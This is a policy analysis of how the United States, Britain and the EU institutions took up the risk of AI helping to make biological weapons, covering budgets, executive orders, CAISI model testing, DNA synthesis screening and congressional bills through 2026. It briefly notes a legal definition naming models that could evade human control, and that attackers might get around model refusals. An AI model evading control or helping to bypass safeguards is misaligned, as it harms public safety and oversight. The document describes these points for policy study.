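The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) monitors infectious disease and advises governments. Its *Statement of revenue and expenditure* (2022) shows revenue of €67 million in 2020, €180 million in 2021 and €96 million in 2022. ECDC has no laboratories of its own, so it pays for capacity elsewhere. In September 2021 it awarded more than €77 million to 24 countries to improve their sequencing and testing, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2021*, an amount equal to 43% of its revenue that year.

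The Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) is a department of the European Commission that develops and buys vaccines, drugs and equipment for health crises. The Commission created it in September 2021 and planned to give it €6 billion for 2022 to 2027.

The European Commission's *Action Plan to enhance preparedness against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security* (2017) shows what the other central bodies could do. The Joint Research Centre was strongest in nuclear security. It trained border officials with real nuclear material and could examine seized samples in ways that most member states could not. Its role in biology was smaller and included coordinating experts on contaminated drinking water. Europol, the EU's police agency, had a CBRN team that the Commission wanted to turn into a "knowledge hub" to analyse threats and help national investigators.

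The plan also asked ECDC to raise awareness of "do-it-yourself" biology, meaning experiments by untrained people outside laboratories. So EU officials were already familiar with the idea that biological skills were spreading to amateurs.

National governments took part in the plan voluntarily. The European Commission could fund training, arrange meetings and ask each government to name a coordinator. It said CBRN expertise was spread unevenly across the EU and scattered among many organisations.

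The defence laboratories belong to the EU's member states or work for them. The French defence procurement agency runs a centre for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) defence at Vert-le-Petit, south of Paris. The German armed forces have the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology in Munich, which confirmed Germany's first case of COVID-19 in January 2020. The Dutch defence ministry relies on TNO, a research organisation established by law, for much of its CBRN research. National secrecy rules apply to these laboratories, and the EU's intelligence centre depends on what national services choose to share.

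EU law did bind companies in some ways. For example, it required exporters in every member state to get a licence for equipment that could help to make a biological weapon. But national authorities issued the licences and punished violations, because EU law leaves most security powers with the member states.

### Testing the order

The United States spent the most, followed by the United Kingdom and then the EU, both in total and per person. American spending in 2022 came to about $36 for each of the country's 332 million people. Britain spent between £3 and £15 per person in 2018, or roughly $4 to $20, if "hundreds of millions" means anything from £200 million to £999 million. ECDC's 2022 budget was 21 cents per EU resident. Comparing the American and British totals is crude but reasonably fair, because both include spending on natural outbreaks.

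The US probably also spent more per head than the UK on military biodefense. The Pentagon's biodefense budget was about $4 per head. To match this, Dstl would have needed to spend about £190 million, or 22% of its income, on biological defence, a large share for only part of one of its 22 capabilities.

The EU's place at the bottom of the ranking is less certain, because it depends on whether its members' spending is counted and on what the British government meant by "hundreds". The EU would need about €1.5 billion a year to match the low end of the British range, £3 per head. HERA's planned budget averages €1 billion a year and ECDC's adds about €0.1 billion, so the 27 national governments would have to contribute only another €400 million between them, and they may well have spent more than that. Matching the high end, £15 per head, would take about €7.6 billion a year, which is much harder.

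Spending per head may be the wrong measure, because a team that tests AI models for biological risk does not have to grow in proportion to a country's population. It needs some people who understand weapons, hold security clearances and can get access to the models. The United States and the United Kingdom both had enough such people to start with, and the extra billions the United States spent made little difference. The EU's central institutions did not have enough, even though German and French specialists worked in Munich and Vert-le-Petit.

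The three governments cannot be clearly ranked on coordination. The United States had unclear lines of authority, but Congress had required a joint strategy and a yearly analysis of spending, and GAO kept checking. Britain had fewer agencies to coordinate, but its board rarely met and its strategy gave no exact figure for spending. The EU's plan called for an advisory group of national coordinators to meet two or three times a year. That would have been more often than the British board met, but each coordinator could promise only what their own government would allow.

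Britain may have been the fastest of the three at redeploying staff. Dstl's *Annual Report & Accounts 2020/21* (2021) records that more than 300 people, about 7% of its workforce, were working on COVID-19 at the peak, and that it converted its biological laboratories into an accredited testing facility. The US Department of Energy also responded quickly to the emergency of 2020, organising its 17 national laboratories into a joint effort against the virus. The American agencies that could not spare one full-time person for a coordinating team look slower, but that request was routine. ECDC could move money faster than people. The laboratory improvements it paid for in September 2021 were due to take until September 2022.

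It is uncertain whether the United States or the United Kingdom was better prepared, so comparing the two is a weak test of the legibility explanation. If Britain gave AI biological risk more prominence than the United States did, that would count only slightly against the explanation. High prominence in the EU's central institutions would count more against it, because they clearly had the least laboratory capacity, secret knowledge and direct power over companies.

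| Measure | United States | United Kingdom | EU central institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 16 departments and agencies; national strategy from 2018 | Split among departments; first strategy in 2018 | Support for member states; voluntary action plan from 2017 |
| Money | $12.1 billion (2022), excluding classified spending | "Hundreds of millions of pounds" a year (2018) | ECDC: €96 million (2022); HERA: €6 billion planned for 2022–27 |
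| Money per head | About $36 | £3 to £15 | €0.21 (ECDC only) |
| Specialist staff and laboratories | USAMRIID, Homeland Security's laboratory, the Energy Department's national laboratories | Dstl (4,456 staff in 2021/22, most not in biology); health and animal health agencies | No biological defence laboratory; small expert teams |
| Secret knowledge | Extensive; former offensive programme | Substantial; former offensive programme | Mostly what member states share |
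| Power to compel companies | Registration and inspection of pathogen laboratories; Defense Production Act | Inspection and notification of pathogen laboratories | Export rules, which national authorities enforce |
| Coordination | Eight-agency committee with unclear authority | Board met twice in over two years | Advisory group of national coordinators |
| Speed of moving staff | Slow in routine work, fast in the pandemic | Over 300 Dstl staff on COVID-19 at the peak | Mainly grants to national laboratories |

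## How US agencies took up the risk

The White House wrote most US policy on AI biological risk and assigned other bodies to carry it out. In 2023 and 2024, it divided the work between older security agencies and a new AI institute in the Department of Commerce. Under the second Trump administration, that institute, renamed CAISI, became the main tester of AI models, while the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) rewrote the rules for risky biological research.

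| Date | Step | Who wrote it | Who got the biological work | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | White House | Homeland Security, Defense, OSTP, Commerce | Repealed January 2025 |
| October 2024 | National Security Memorandum 25 | White House | US AI Safety Institute, Energy, Homeland Security | Replaced June 2026 |
| November 2024 | TRAINS taskforce | US AI Safety Institute | Experts from member agencies | Continues under CAISI |
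| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 on biological research | White House | OSTP and research funders | In force |
| June 2025 | Renaming of the institute as CAISI | Commerce | CAISI | In force |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | White House | CAISI, OSTP, research funders | Nonbinding |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 on advanced models | White House | Nobody (cybersecurity only) | In force |
| July 2026 | Policy on high-risk life sciences research | OSTP | Research funders | In force |
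| September 2026 | White House accord with AI companies | White House | The companies | Voluntary |

### The order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and colleagues count 100 actions in it for 50 federal bodies. They describe its biosecurity tasks as the first federal directions to cover AI and biotechnology together. Sherwood-Randall was Biden's homeland security adviser, so she is describing her own administration's work.

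The order was most concerned with what it called dual-use foundation models. Its definition gave three examples of what such a model might do: make it much easier for non-experts to create or use CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. CBRN weapons are one of three risks named in that definition, compared with one of four in the EU's code. They would make up a much smaller share of the full order, which also dealt with discrimination, fraud and job losses.

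Biden used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government about the training, ownership and safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Biological AI models are usually much smaller than the leading chatbots, so the higher threshold would have missed nearly all of them.

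Evo 2, the genetic model with 40 billion parameters, illustrates the difference. A common rule of thumb for the computation used in training is:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data*

Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so training it took roughly 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or about 2.2 × 10²⁴, operations. This is 22 times the biological threshold but about a 45th of the general one. Evo 2 came out a month after the order was repealed, so nobody had to decide whether its developers should report it. Computation is a crude proxy for danger. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data, which a count of operations does not reflect.

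The order also required the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biology from the National Academies, which published it in March 2025. Homeland Security had to assess how AI could help someone make CBRN weapons, and OSTP had to write a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. Synthesis companies make DNA to a customer's specification, so screening can stop someone from turning a dangerous design into physical material, whether or not AI helped with the design.

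OSTP issued the screening framework in 2024. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened every order, verified anyone asking for dangerous sequences and reported suspicious requests. The White House could make this a condition of federal grants but could not impose it on private buyers who took no federal money.

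Screening of DNA synthesis orders supports the prediction that governments would use tools they already had. The Department of Health and Human Services had published voluntary screening guidance in 2010, long before chatbots became a concern. The reporting duty is weaker evidence because, although the Defense Production Act was an existing power, no biodefense agency had used it to find out how a company trains AI models.

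Homeland Security's assessment is the clearest case of an existing weapons-defence office writing the report. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished it in April 2024 and warned that AI could lower the barriers for attackers at every level of skill, and that known gaps in biological and chemical security rules would matter more as use of AI spread. But the office wrote the report because the White House had told the department to, which counts against the prediction that biodefense bodies would act first.

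The wider biodefense community may also have been late. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote in a workshop summary that AI and biology had been a "new boutique issue" two years earlier, which would be early 2024, a few months after the order. One remark is thin evidence, though, and the White House had its own biodefense specialists. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, describes leading a team there that assessed plans for pandemic influenza in 2023. Such specialists may have pushed for the order's biological parts. If they did, the initiative came from biodefense experts near the president, and the agencies with the laboratories and budgets followed.

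### Dividing up the tests

In October 2024 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which divided the testing of AI models by type of threat. The National Security Agency would test for cyber threats and the Department of Energy for nuclear and radiological ones. No single agency was responsible for chemical and biological threats. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had founded less than a year earlier, would run voluntary tests before models were released. The institute and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security would also plan classified tests together, in consultation with the Defense Department.

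This division fits poorly with a simple version of the legibility explanation. The United States had spent tens of billions of dollars on biodefense, and its large biodefense apparatus made the risk easy to recognise but hard to assign. The White House could give testing for nuclear risks to the Department of Energy, which owned the nuclear laboratories and held most of the relevant secrets. It had to split testing for biological risks among several departments because knowledge of pathogens, weapons and intelligence was spread across them, and none could direct the others.

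The memorandum also gave the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the more specialised task of developing voluntary standards for publishing computational models of biology and chemistry, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. This was one of the few times the White House dealt directly with biological AI models after the 2023 order.

The plan for classified chemical and biological tests was due within 210 days, in late May 2025. Biden had left office by then.

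In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its first members came from the Defense Department, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The taskforce gave the small, new institute access to expertise it could not have built quickly, without requiring any of the older agencies to take orders from another.

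The taskforce outlasted the administration that created it. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, experts from across government may take part in CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. Tests of AI models were the hard case for the prediction about inherited tools. The American tests mix new and old, since an AI body runs them and security agencies supply some of the knowledge.

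### What the Trump administration kept

President Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The repeal ended the companies' reporting duty, which had a lower threshold for biological models. He left the October 2024 memorandum in place for the time being.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a deliberate break with Biden's approach to AI safety. The department still told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks, giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The administration disliked much of the AI safety agenda but kept the part that resembled ordinary national security. This is some of the best American evidence for the legibility explanation, although officials may also have thought these risks were the most serious.

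The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60*, the president had assigned it to his science adviser, his "AI and Crypto Czar" and his national security adviser, so no biodefense agency led the drafting. The plan called for the government to test the most capable models for CBRN, explosive and cyber risks. It also recommended requiring every institution with federal research money to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, and enforcing this requirement rather than relying on the suppliers' own assurances.

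The Action Plan was nonbinding, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that its priorities had not yet become new policies. That conclusion was too sweeping, since CAISI had been testing models. But the administration had itself created a gap in DNA screening when Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025. The order superseded the 2024 screening framework and required OSTP to revise it. Two months later, the Action Plan recommended stronger screening.

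The May order mainly addressed risky research and laboratory accidents. It targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily, and could have serious consequences for society. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, agencies had to suspend funding for such work in the United States at least until the new policy was ready. Researchers who broke the new grant terms risked losing eligibility for grants for five years.

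The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research by listing outcomes such as greater transmissibility. But it did not specify which consequences for society would count as "significant", and researchers would need to know that to tell whether their work qualified. An article in Issues in Science and Technology (2025) was therefore only partly right that the order did not define its terms. The article also criticized the order for not providing resources to carry it out.

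OSTP took 441 days to replace the research policy, although it had a 120-day deadline. It approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from ASPR, the health department's emergency-preparedness arm. The NIH began applying the policy to grants eight days later, with *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy also called for an interagency group to monitor AI and biology, Nextgov reported. The administration's most specific new measure on AI biological risk in 2026 therefore came through the old system for overseeing laboratories.

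The US government also favored familiar tools in its export controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued one rule controlling advanced chips and the weights of closed AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and another controlling certain laboratory equipment. Trump officials announced in May that they would rescind the first. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, they kept restrictions on exports of certain DNA synthesis tools and software. These restrictions are closer to traditional weapons policy than the rule on chips and weights, but the comparison is imperfect because that rule also threatened far larger commercial interests.

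### What CAISI can do

By May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with five companies. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements dated from August 2024 and that CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. This matters for biology because evaluators learn little about a model's capabilities if it refuses to answer dangerous questions, and an attacker might get around the refusals. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where evaluators can compare a model's answers with secret government information.

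The announcement gives no figures for CAISI's staff or budget. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in the 2024 fiscal year, less than 0.1% of what the government spent on biodefense in 2022. A body of this size can test models only if other agencies lend it staff and the companies that make them cooperate.

The announcement also includes no biological results. In late 2024 the institute published some findings on biological capabilities from tests it ran jointly with its British counterpart. CAISI has good reason to keep the details secret, because a precise account of where a model helps could guide an attacker. But it could publish an overall judgement without that danger, as the companies do for their own models. Outsiders know that it has run 40 evaluations, but not how many covered biology or whether any changed a company's decision to release a model.

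The government also cannot act on its own in response to a bad result. According to the Belfer Center report, the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models before release or stopping their deployment. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, reported growing calls in September for the government to replace voluntary consultations with reviews and safety standards, possibly centred at CAISI. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national-security risks.

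### Cybersecurity moves ahead in 2026

Biology was missing from several of the administration's main AI documents in 2026. In March the White House proposed a framework for federal AI legislation that contained no safeguards for biological risks. It also asked Congress to override state laws that placed undue burdens on AI companies.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The review is voluntary and covers only cybersecurity. CAISI can still test for biological risk under separate agreements, which the order did not expand.

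Three days later Trump replaced the October 2024 memorandum with a new one, NSPM-11. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes measures to speed up the military's use of AI and does not mention biological weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reports that the tasks with deadlines go to the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the intelligence director, the National Security Agency and the government's budget and personnel offices. The 15 addressees of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) do not include the health secretary or the commerce secretary. The health department had most of the biodefense budget in 2022, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

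The memorandum itself or classified instructions could still include biological tasks that don't appear in the fact sheet or the list of addressees. But Biden's 2024 memorandum had assigned biological testing to several agencies, and its replacement seems to have been written instead to get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers.

The most likely reason for the focus on cybersecurity is that the cyber danger had become more concrete. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues link the June order to concern about the hacking abilities of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos. A cyber capability is easier to demonstrate because testers can let a model attack a real computer system and see whether it gets in, while nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. The legibility explanation is consistent with this, since cybersecurity agencies also had a mandate and tools. But those agencies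 already existed in 2023, so institutions alone do not explain why cybersecurity moved ahead in 2026.

Security experts were still worried about biology. Bettelheim and Owens describe a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national-security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In it, 70% believed that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or would within two to three years.

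Biological risk came up again in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Panjabi confirms that these controls should cover biosecurity, but objects that companies still largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the terms as "police yourselves".

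Panjabi's alternative, drawn from his work on outbreaks, is to agree in advance on what would trigger a response to AI. In 2023 the White House learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. His team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would trigger an emergency response. They checked the data, found no such spread, and did not alert the president. For AI, one trigger would be evidence that a person without advanced training had used it to solve laboratory problems that normally need an expert. Another would be an order to a DNA supplier for a dangerous sequence that AI had generated.

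Agreed triggers would make the accord's general promise on biosecurity easier to check, but officials would have to notice the signals in time. A company may not know what a user does in a laboratory, and a DNA supplier may not know that AI produced a sequence. Panjabi therefore wants independent tests of models before release and tools that trace the output of biological design systems.

The accord now has some deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could determine how closely anyone checks the companies' work on biology.

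### Cuts to biodefense since 2025

While CAISI was signing agreements, parts of the older biodefense system were shrinking. On 27 March 2025 the health department announced a reorganisation that would cut its workforce from 82,000 to 62,000. In August it said it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. In its 2026 budget request, the administration proposed dissolving Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which had written the 2024 report on AI, and moving its functions elsewhere in the department. Gerald Parker, the White House's head of biosecurity, resigned in July 2025.

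Most of the health department's staff worked on other things, so its figures overstate the loss to biodefense in one respect. The mRNA projects were more closely related, but they were meant for responding to outbreaks. The proposal to dissolve the weapons office involved far less money but is more relevant, because that office had people who had already studied the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons.

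A commentary in the Washington Examiner defended the changes, arguing that the reorganisation let the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concentrate on deadly pathogens and made ASPR the backbone of civilian biodefense. The Pentagon was also paying more attention to biodefense. Tune (2026) reported from a March conference that Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence and for chemical and biological defence, was leading an effort to deter biological attacks. *DOW, NIH Sign Agreement on Medical Countermeasures* (Edwards 2026) reported that the Pentagon and the NIH agreed in September to work together on medical countermeasures against CBRN threats and emerging diseases. These steps do not replace lost staff, but they suggest that American biodefense was not declining everywhere.

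Outside experts mostly thought US biodefense needed rebuilding. According to the CGSR summary, many experts considered the country more vulnerable to biological threats than ever. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* called for more biodefense staff on the National Security Council and an update to the 2022 biodefense strategy. A report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026) proposed a new intelligence unit for biological threats and a biosafety and biosecurity capability in the Commerce Department.

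Sherwood-Randall and colleagues proposed two larger institutions, neither of which has been created. The National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve (NSBRR) would let the government call on private companies' laboratories, computing power and factories in an emergency, much as the Civil Reserve Air Fleet lets it call on commercial aircraft. The National Institute for Bioresilience (NIBR), a public-private body with its own computers and biological data, would develop AI to study threats and design countermeasures.

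The cuts only weakly support the prediction that the risk becomes less prominent when the apparatus shrinks. The Action Plan of July 2025 still included AI biological risk, four months after the health department announced its job cuts. The main AI documents of spring 2026 left it out, as the prediction would suggest, but the new hacking abilities explain that better than the loss of health officials does. By September the risk was back in the accord. Less than two years of cuts may also be too short a period to test the prediction, because a department's leaders can keep repeating its experts' warnings long after those experts have left.

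## How Congress and its biotechnology commission took up the risk

A president can repeal another president's orders, as Trump did in January 2025, and the White House has little power over companies that take no federal money. An act of Congress is harder to undo and can bind everyone. But Congress has passed no law that gives an agency broad power over AI in biology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November. Lawmakers did set up a commission on biotechnology and security before ChatGPT existed, and they have since held hearings and introduced many bills.

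### What Congress asked the commission to do

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in its annual defense policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act, for the 2022 financial year, which was enacted in December 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) describes it as an independent commission in the legislative branch with 12 members. Four are members of Congress, two Republicans and two Democrats: Senators Todd Young and Alex Padilla and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. Young is the chair. The members from outside Congress include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dawn Meyerriecks, who used to run science and technology at the CIA.

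The commission was unusually well placed to notice AI biological risk because it could read classified material, and its four lawmakers could turn its advice into bills. But by law, its main task was to work out how to "advance and secure the development of biotechnology" for national security. Securing biotechnology could mean preventing its misuse, but it could also mean protecting trade secrets.

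The commission delivered an interim report in December 2023 and a series of white papers on AI and biology in January 2024. The fourth, NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio*, sets out 11 ideas that the commission was considering. Seven would promote American innovation, for example by giving biologists their own high-performance computers. Three deal with possible harm:

- Agencies, developers and scientific journals would write guidance on publishing the code of potentially harmful models.
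- NIST would oversee an independent group to assess the biological risks of AI models.
- Intelligence agencies would report each year on emerging threats.

The remaining idea is a study comparing American biotechnology with that of the country's adversaries. It appears in the paper under the heading "Assessing future risk", so the staff evidently also saw falling behind as a risk.

The proposal for NIST resembles the work that the US AI Safety Institute, then a new part of NIST, was about to begin. The commission saw the need for such tests early, but it was the White House and the Commerce Department that acted on it.

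### Six pages out of 146

NSCEB's final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, came out on 8 April 2025. It makes 49 recommendations and calls for the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years to draw private capital into biotechnology. That minimum averages $3 billion a year, a quarter of what the government spent on all biodefense in 2022.

Young and his vice chair, Michelle Rozo, wrote in the report that the commission had still thought the United States was ahead of China a little over a year earlier, which would be around the time of the interim report. They now believed the United States was falling behind in key areas. The executive summary opens with an imaginary crisis that involves a drug shortage but no release of a pathogen. In it, researchers in Shanghai discover a cure for cancer, and China withholds it from Americans during a confrontation over Taiwan.

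The contents page allows a rough measure of the report's priorities. The main text fills 146 pages. One of its 20 numbered sections, "Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology", is about safety and misuse, and it runs from page 116 to page 121:

*6 ÷ 146 = 4.1%*

Sections with China in their titles take up 18 pages, or 12%. The introduction's passages on how the United States is falling behind and why it must win the "biotechnology race" bring the total to 22 pages, or 15%.

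Section titles are only a rough guide to how much space each subject gets. China also comes up in sections whose titles don't name it, so 12% is probably too low. Seven of the 18 pages, though, are about keeping adversaries from using American biotechnology against the United States, which could include weapons. Counting all seven as misuse would raise misuse's share to 9% and lower China's to about 8%. But those pages concern misuse by a rival state, while much of the debate about AI concerns novices with a chatbot. Misuse gets more weight in the commission's four guiding principles than in its page count. One of the four is to develop international standards for biosafety and biosecurity, working with China "where prudent".

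NSCEB posted the report again in July 2026, apparently without revising it. That version has the same April 2025 date, contents page and opening summary. The commission seems to have kept the same emphasis even though AI models had become much more capable in the meantime.

This is a problem for a simple version of the legibility explanation. The commission recognised early that AI was changing biology, but it mainly used the category of technological rivalry and drew a comparison with China's tactics in semiconductors. Existing categories can explain both why one body sees a race and why another sees a weapon, so the explanation predicts nothing unless it specifies beforehand which category an institution will use. The wording of the 2021 law would have been a good guide to the commission's choice.

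The commission's members in Congress have introduced bills with a similar emphasis. Young and Bice proposed a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House, one of the commission's main recommendations. Young and Khanna proposed sequencing the DNA of organisms on public lands for databases that AI could use. NSCEB's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026) summarises another bill, which would have NIST set standards to make biological data ready for AI models. Better data could help a model design medicines, but some of it could also help design pathogens. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore want the government to restrict access to the most dangerous datasets.

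### Hearings from 2023 to 2026

Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, may have been the first member of Congress to raise the issue formally. On 25 October 2022, five weeks before the release of ChatGPT, she wrote to the White House's national security adviser and science office, urging them to address biosecurity risks from AI. Her letter is the earliest item specifically about AI in a list of federal actions in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Eshoo fits two rival accounts of where the concern came from, because she chaired the House subcommittee on health, which handles laws on pandemic preparedness, and represented part of Silicon Valley.

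In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that within two or three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. His testimony brought wider attention to an issue already before Congress, where Eshoo had proposed a bill on screening DNA orders four days earlier.

In December 2025 the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing devoted to the subject. The chairman, John Joyce, a physician, asked whether existing safeguards and reporting systems were adequate. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security submitted written testimony, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025), and answered questions. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025),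 a Republican member asked her what Congress should do beyond Trump's order of May 2025. She replied that Congress could make DNA screening mandatory nationwide and ask the White House science office why its new policy on dangerous research had not appeared.

The other two exchanges in the committee's account were about detection. Dan Crenshaw, who had co-sponsored a 2023 bill on AI and biosecurity with Eshoo, asked how AI could help identify biological risks. Another member asked about early signs of misuse, and a witness described software that estimates whether a sample contains engineered DNA. The committee chose these excerpts for a press release, so they may not represent the whole hearing.

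A subcommittee of the House Science Committee held the next hearing, "Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity: Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race", on 16 September 2026. The committee listed three witnesses, one each from Johns Hopkins, the American Enterprise Institute and the Hoover Institution, the last two being conservative-leaning research centres. It filed the hearing under global competitiveness, oversight and research security. The title sounds much more like the commission's report than the previous year's title did, but a different committee chose it, so it does not show that Congress as a whole had changed its view.

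### Bills to study the risk

The least demanding bills, such as Eshoo and Crenshaw's AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, introduced in 2023, would only have required the government to study the problem. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, the bill would have made the health department's preparedness office assess the risk and summarise its findings in the National Health Security Strategy. It would have put no duties on AI companies, yet expired without a committee vote. By then, Biden's order of October 2023 had told Homeland Security to write a similar assessment, which may have made the bill seem less necessary.

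Two later bills revived the idea. In 2025 Senators Ted Budd and Edward Markey proposed that the health department write a strategy for AI-related threats to public health. In April 2026 Senator Tim Kaine and Budd proposed the *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require an analysis of the risks of engineering biology and extend the annual briefings to Congress on the national biodefense strategy.

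### Bills to screen DNA orders

Members of Congress have introduced more bills on DNA screening than on any other response to the risk. Mehta and Hopkins count 3 federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. Those 18 include orders, reports, letters and announcements, as well as five bills, none of which has become law.

To explain the rise, Mehta and Hopkins use the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics come together. The pandemic and AI drew attention to the problem. Voluntary screening by DNA suppliers was the available solution. The politics were favourable because both parties saw a security issue and large suppliers wanted rules that would also bind their competitors. This account suggests that having a familiar tool was not enough and that industry support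 was also needed.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the most ambitious of these bills in January 2026. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require the commerce secretary to write binding rules making suppliers check every customer and every sequence, whoever was paying. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) traces the bill partly to the biotechnology commission's recommendation for better oversight of biosafety and biosecurity. So the commission's six pages on harms may have influenced legislation more than their length suggests. Even this bill was presented in the language of competition. Cotton's office promised in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) to ensure American leadership in biosecurity.

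While the bill was pending, the White House replaced the 2024 screening framework that Trump's order had set aside. It did so on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has verified. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

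The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, wants Congress to close this gap by combining the Cotton–Klobuchar bill with a similar House bill. The Congressional Research Service points out another limit: the policy puts duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI model developers.

### Bills to test AI models

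Other bills would regulate the models themselves. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the strictest in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require developers to submit models above a set level of computing power to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The choice of a department with weapons laboratories fits the legibility explanation, but the bill covers AI risks in general, so biology was not the only reason for it.

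Most proposals would instead build on the Commerce Department's testing body, now called CAISI, which the executive branch created without legislation. Two bills in 2024 would have given the body a basis in law, but both expired. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) shows that they still needed considerable drafting work. The Senate version, from Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, said that "the Director" would set up the body but didn't specify which agency's director.

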